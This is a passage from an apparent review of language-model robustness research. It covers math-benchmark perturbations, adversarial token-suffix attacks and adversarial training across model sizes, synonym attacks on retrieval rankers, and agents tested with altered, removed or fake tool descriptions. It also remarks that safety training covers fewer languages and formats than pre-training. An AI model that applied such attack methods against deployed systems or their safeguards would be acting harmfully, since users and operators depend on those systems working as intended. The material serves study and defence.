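The best-known evidence on mathematics is *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested seemed to do worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign that the models did not really reason. They also added a clause that seems relevant but isn't. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), this lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and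 in another study, reordering independent premises lowered it by over 30%.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the models. After accounting for differences in difficulty between templates, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20. For 5 of those 8, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

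The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. The larger numbers accounted for the effect in half of the remaining cases, so some models may have had more trouble with the arithmetic than with the reasoning. But a non-significant result doesn't show that a model's accuracy stayed the same. With only 100 original questions, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the comparison could miss a modest decline.

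The reanalysis therefore shows that the original effect was less general than it had seemed. It covered the same models, so it does not show that newer ones have improved. The evidence for improvement comes mainly from Golikov and colleagues, who found that the strongest models they tested lost little accuracy under changes much stranger than new names. That evidence is indirect, because they did not change the numbers or the solution method. Their AIME problems were also public before the models came out, so the models may have matched some of them to training data after decoding them.

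### Larger models and deliberate attacks

Adversarial attacks, unlike paraphrases and new layouts, are chosen to make a particular model fail. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone helps against them. They trained language models to classify text, for example as spam or not. The models came from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and the Qwen2.5 family. An attack added a short string of tokens to each text, chosen to make the model err without changing the correct label.

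Among models without adversarial training, larger ones were often but not always more robust. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in a task that involved picking the longer of two words.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. In each round, they attacked a random selection of the training texts and added the attacked versions to the training data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust, but more total computation, because they need more computation per example.

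The protection carried over to a weaker type of attack. When the added string appeared slightly before the end of the text, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. So even the largest models had learned a defence that depended on where the string appeared in training. KataGo's defence failed in a similar way against new versions of the ring attack.

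At every model size tested, an attacker could keep up with the defender while increasing computation more slowly. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse, but the trend would have to continue well beyond the models they tested. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, generally covers fewer languages and formats than pre-training.

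A study of search engines found a similar contrast between models with and without adversarial training. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, studied networks that turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank documents by how well the lists match. The attack replaced words in a document with synonyms to move it up the ranking. After ordinary training, robustness tended to improve with model size and data, but too erratically to fit a formula. After adversarial training, it improved smoothly. For n training examples, the loss under attack followed

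loss = (2,810 / n)^0.80 + 0.07.

The formula gives a loss of 0.22 for 30,000 examples and 0.09 for 480,000. Each doubling of the data removes about 43% of the loss above the floor of 0.07. The close fit is limited evidence for the formula, because Liu and colleagues fitted three constants to only five dataset sizes. Still, both studies suggest that the benefit of scale becomes more predictable once the training data include attacks.

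### Agents whose tools change

A language model working as an agent carries out tasks by calling software tools. It reads a list of the tools' names and descriptions, chooses one and fills in its inputs. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses the term "interface drift" for changes to how a deployed tool appears to the model that leave the tool's function the same, such as when an engineer renames the tool or rewrites its description.

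*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested the agent Hunyuan-3-High on 25 tasks, and it completed 16 with the original tools. The researchers then made 67 changes to the tools, such as replacing a description, removing a file-reading tool or advertising a compression tool that did not exist. They compared the agent's performance after each change with its performance on the same task before the change.

Replacing a tool's description, the smallest change, lowered the success rate most, while the largest changes, adding a fake tool or removing a real one, lowered it by only about five points. This is plausible, because the agent relies on the description to decide what a tool does. The drop shows a lack of robustness only if the new description was still accurate, since an agent given wrong information may fail however well it reasons. Removing a tool isn't a meaning-preserving change either, because the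 task may depend on it. With one agent and 25 tasks, the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

Training on varied interfaces helps, but sometimes only a little. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) combines such training with standard tool names and a penalty for answering differently when only the interface changes. The robustness gap of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that had already learned to use tools, narrowed only from 10.2 to 8.4 points on interface changes not seen in training.
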